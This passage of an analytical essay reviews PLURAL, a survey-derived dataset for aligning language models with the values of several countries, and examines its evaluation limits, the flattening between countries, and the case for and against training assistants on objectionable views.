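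The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of the real answers. PLURAL's records systematically cover 41 groups of questions about values, whereas each persona produced only five records, on subjects the models chose. Some of the advantage could therefore come from asking about work, family and authority. To isolate the effect of the answers, researchers would have to give the models the same 41 groups and let them invent each respondent's opinions. The personas were also only a rough match for India, because the researchers selected every description that contained the letters "india", which could include people from Indiana.

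### Judgments from India, Brazil and Japan

In a blind test, 104 people from India, Brazil and Japan each read ten questions with two answers, one from the original Llama and one from PLURAL's model for their country, and chose the answer more typical of values commonly held there. PLURAL's model won 66 percent of the time overall, with 72 percent in India, 71 percent in Japan and 58 percent in Brazil, where the result was not statistically significant. Against a model trained on Community Alignment, PLURAL's model won 62 percent of the time in India but only 52 percent in Brazil.

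These percentages come from the 36 questions on which GPT-5 Mini's scores for the two models differed most. Choosing those questions made the differences easier to see, but it means the percentages don't describe ordinary questions. The evaluators weren't typical of their countries either. Across both comparisons, 53 of the 68 Indians were men and 52 were under 30.

The wording of the question may favor stereotypes, because "typical of Japan" refers to a community's perceived expectations, not its members' personal values. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society emphasizes harmony but that they cared more about individual expression. Agarwal and colleagues also asked evaluators which answer fitted their own values, but did not report the results because the samples were too small to represent a population. When the trained model proposed a WhatsApp group for planning a family reunion,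 an Indian evaluator called this "quintessentially Indian". The remark suggests local knowledge but is weak evidence about values.

### Five models that are nearly alike

The real GLOBE profiles of the five countries differ by 0.494 points on average, measured in the same way as the error. The five trained models differ by only 0.089 points, or 18 percent of the real variation. The records are not the only cause of this flattening between countries, because supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone kept just 23 percent of the variation after one pass through the data and 30 percent after two. Ziaei measured a different effect, the narrowing within countries.

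Models this similar would probably do almost as well for one another's countries. Suppose a model trained on another country's data, say Zimbabwe's, is a typical 0.089 points from the Indian one. Its error for India can then be at most 0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032, because two profiles that are close to each other must be at similar distances from a third. Even at that maximum, the error would be about 21 percent below the original Llama model's 1.304, compared with 27.7 percent for the model trained on Indian data, so about three quarters of India's improvement would remain. Agarwal and colleagues don't report this test, and the distances between particular pairs of models may differ from the average.

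Since none of the five countries is Western, a shift that all five models share could still be a correction of the Western default, but it could also bring the models closer to Western and non-Western countries alike. On performance orientation, which measures how much a society rewards achievement, American managers scored 6.14 and Chinese managers 5.67 in GLOBE, while the four American models that Karinshak and colleagues tested in 2024 averaged 4.53 on the open questions. Training that raised such a model's score would reduce its error for both countries. Testing the five PLURAL models against the American and German profiles would help distinguish the two explanations. If the Indian model also came closer to American managers, its lower error for India would be poor evidence of reduced Western drift.

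The results for Brazil suggest that moving toward the worldwide average explains some of the gains. Agarwal and colleagues chose Brazil for further tests partly because it is farther from that average than India is, so a model can't improve there just by moving toward it. With two Qwen models, training on the Brazilian records reduced the error by only 6.7 and 6.0 percent. The researchers had not adjusted the training settings for Qwen, which may also have limited the gains.

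Other researchers found that training models directly on survey answers reduced the differences between simulated people from different countries. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six models with supervised fine-tuning on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They then gave the models personas of other respondents and measured how closely each answer matched the real person's and how much the answers of personas from different countries disagreed. The match improved for all six models, but disagreement fell. On a scale from 0 to 100, disagreement among real people was 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training, and all scored below 11 afterward.

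Nearly all the trained models answered "Do not trust very much" for every persona when asked how much they trust people of another nationality. Only 26.9 percent of real respondents gave that answer, while 53.8 percent said they trust such people somewhat. The models had converged on a middle option that is never very far from anyone's answer. Leaving American and Australian respondents out of the training data did not prevent this collapse to a single answer, so an excess of Western answers is unlikely to be the main cause.

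The measure of disagreement mixes variation between countries with variation within them. If half the people in each of two countries say yes to a question, two people drawn from different countries will disagree half the time, even though the countries don't differ. The drop from 37.9 to below 11 therefore combines flattening with narrowing. PLURAL's 18 percent is a purer measure of flattening because it is based only on the countries' averages.

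Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, ran the kind of cross-test that PLURAL lacks. They trained a separate version of a model on survey data for each of ten cultures and had every version judge whether texts from all ten were offensive. For Llama 3.1 8B, the version trained for a culture was often not the best at judging that culture's texts, and on average it reached only 76 percent of the best version's score. Part of the improvement over the untrained models came from following instructions better, since the share of invalid replies from the standard assistant version fell from 21.2 to 10.8 percent.

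They recommend adding descriptions of social situations to the survey data. Adding examples from NormAd, a collection of everyday norms, raised the figure for Llama from 76 to 89 percent and the figures for two other models by less. Adding Wikipedia articles as well brought Llama back to 76 percent and left the other two below their starting figures. PLURAL applies the same idea by turning survey answers into situations. But a high figure doesn't prove that the versions are distinct, because ten identical versions would score 100 percent.

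### Gender equality and the limits of representation

Training on PLURAL improved seven of the nine GLOBE dimensions on average across the five countries. Gender egalitarianism, where models start very far from people, barely changed. In tests by Karinshak and colleagues, the open-ended answers of American models averaged 6.83 and those of Chinese models 6.23, while American managers scored 5.06 and Chinese managers 3.68. The result depends on the format, since the same American models averaged only 3.77 when they rated the survey's own statements.

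Agarwal and colleagues suggest that safety training keeps the models from shifting, because matching some countries more closely would require them to endorse unequal rights to work. This is plausible but untested. The models that wrote the records might also have softened such views, and a check of 50 records could easily miss that. In addition, the models moved away from the countries' scores on humane orientation, which covers kindness and generosity, and a conflict with equal rights is unlikely to explain that.

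Even after safety training, a model's position on rights in general can vary with the language and instructions it is given. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, gave 11 models scenarios in which a government restricts a right from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Most models endorsed the restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-3.5 averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. An instruction to defend government authority also changed the answers considerably. The scenarios did not single out women, so models' support for gender equality may be more stable than their support for the rights tested.

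PLURAL includes views that many developers would not want an assistant to promote. If a respondent said that bribery is justifiable or that men should have more right to a job than women, the preferred response argues for that view. Agarwal and colleagues kept such answers deliberately and let others decide how to use them.

The argument for keeping objectionable answers is that a dataset of people's values should contain the values people have. A developer who deletes these answers decides which of a population's beliefs count. Deletion would also remove more answers from countries where fewer people support equal rights, making those countries look more Western than they are. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) defends a similar position for tests of models under the motto "measurement before prescription". On this view, describing what people believe does not imply that all beliefs are equally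 valid, and it informs a later debate about which ones a model should follow.

The argument against is that preference tuning on PLURAL records teaches an assistant to give advice, not just to describe views, because each preferred response is advice that a model wrote to be convincing. The people who hold a view are often not the ones who bear its consequences. If a manager asks which applicant to hire and the assistant recommends the man because jobs are scarce, the woman who loses the job may never have agreed that men should come first. A model trained on a whole country's answers would also give this advice to the many people there who reject it. The Universal Declaration is meant to protect people when a local majority would deny them a right.

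Both arguments can be correct because they concern different uses of the same answer. The table shows three such uses for an invented respondent who agrees that men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce.

| Use | What the model produces |
|---|---|
| Recording | This man agreed with the statement. |
| Predicting | About 60 percent of men like him in his country would agree. |
| Endorsing | You should hire the male applicant. |

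Several other datasets built from surveys cover only prediction. *WorldValuesBench* tests how well models predict the ratings of 94,728 World Values Survey participants from their demographics. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) trains models on the answer distributions of different groups, and their predictions were 32 to 46 percent closer to the real distributions than those of the best alternatives. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, lists another dataset that turns survey records into detailed personas for testing models. A model trained to predict survey answers can report that most people in a country favor men for scarce jobs and still advise a manager to ignore the applicants' sex.

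Simulated users have to express such views where real people hold them. The objection applies later, when a developer trains an assistant on the choices those simulated users make. If a simulated manager prefers the response that recommends the man, that may be an accurate prediction, but preference tuning on it teaches the assistant to give the same advice. Because every PLURAL record comes from a known group of survey questions, a developer could use all the records to build or test simulated users, but leave out some, such as those on bribery or women's right to work, when training an assistant. Someone would have to decide which questions to leave out, and people in the countries concerned may disagree.
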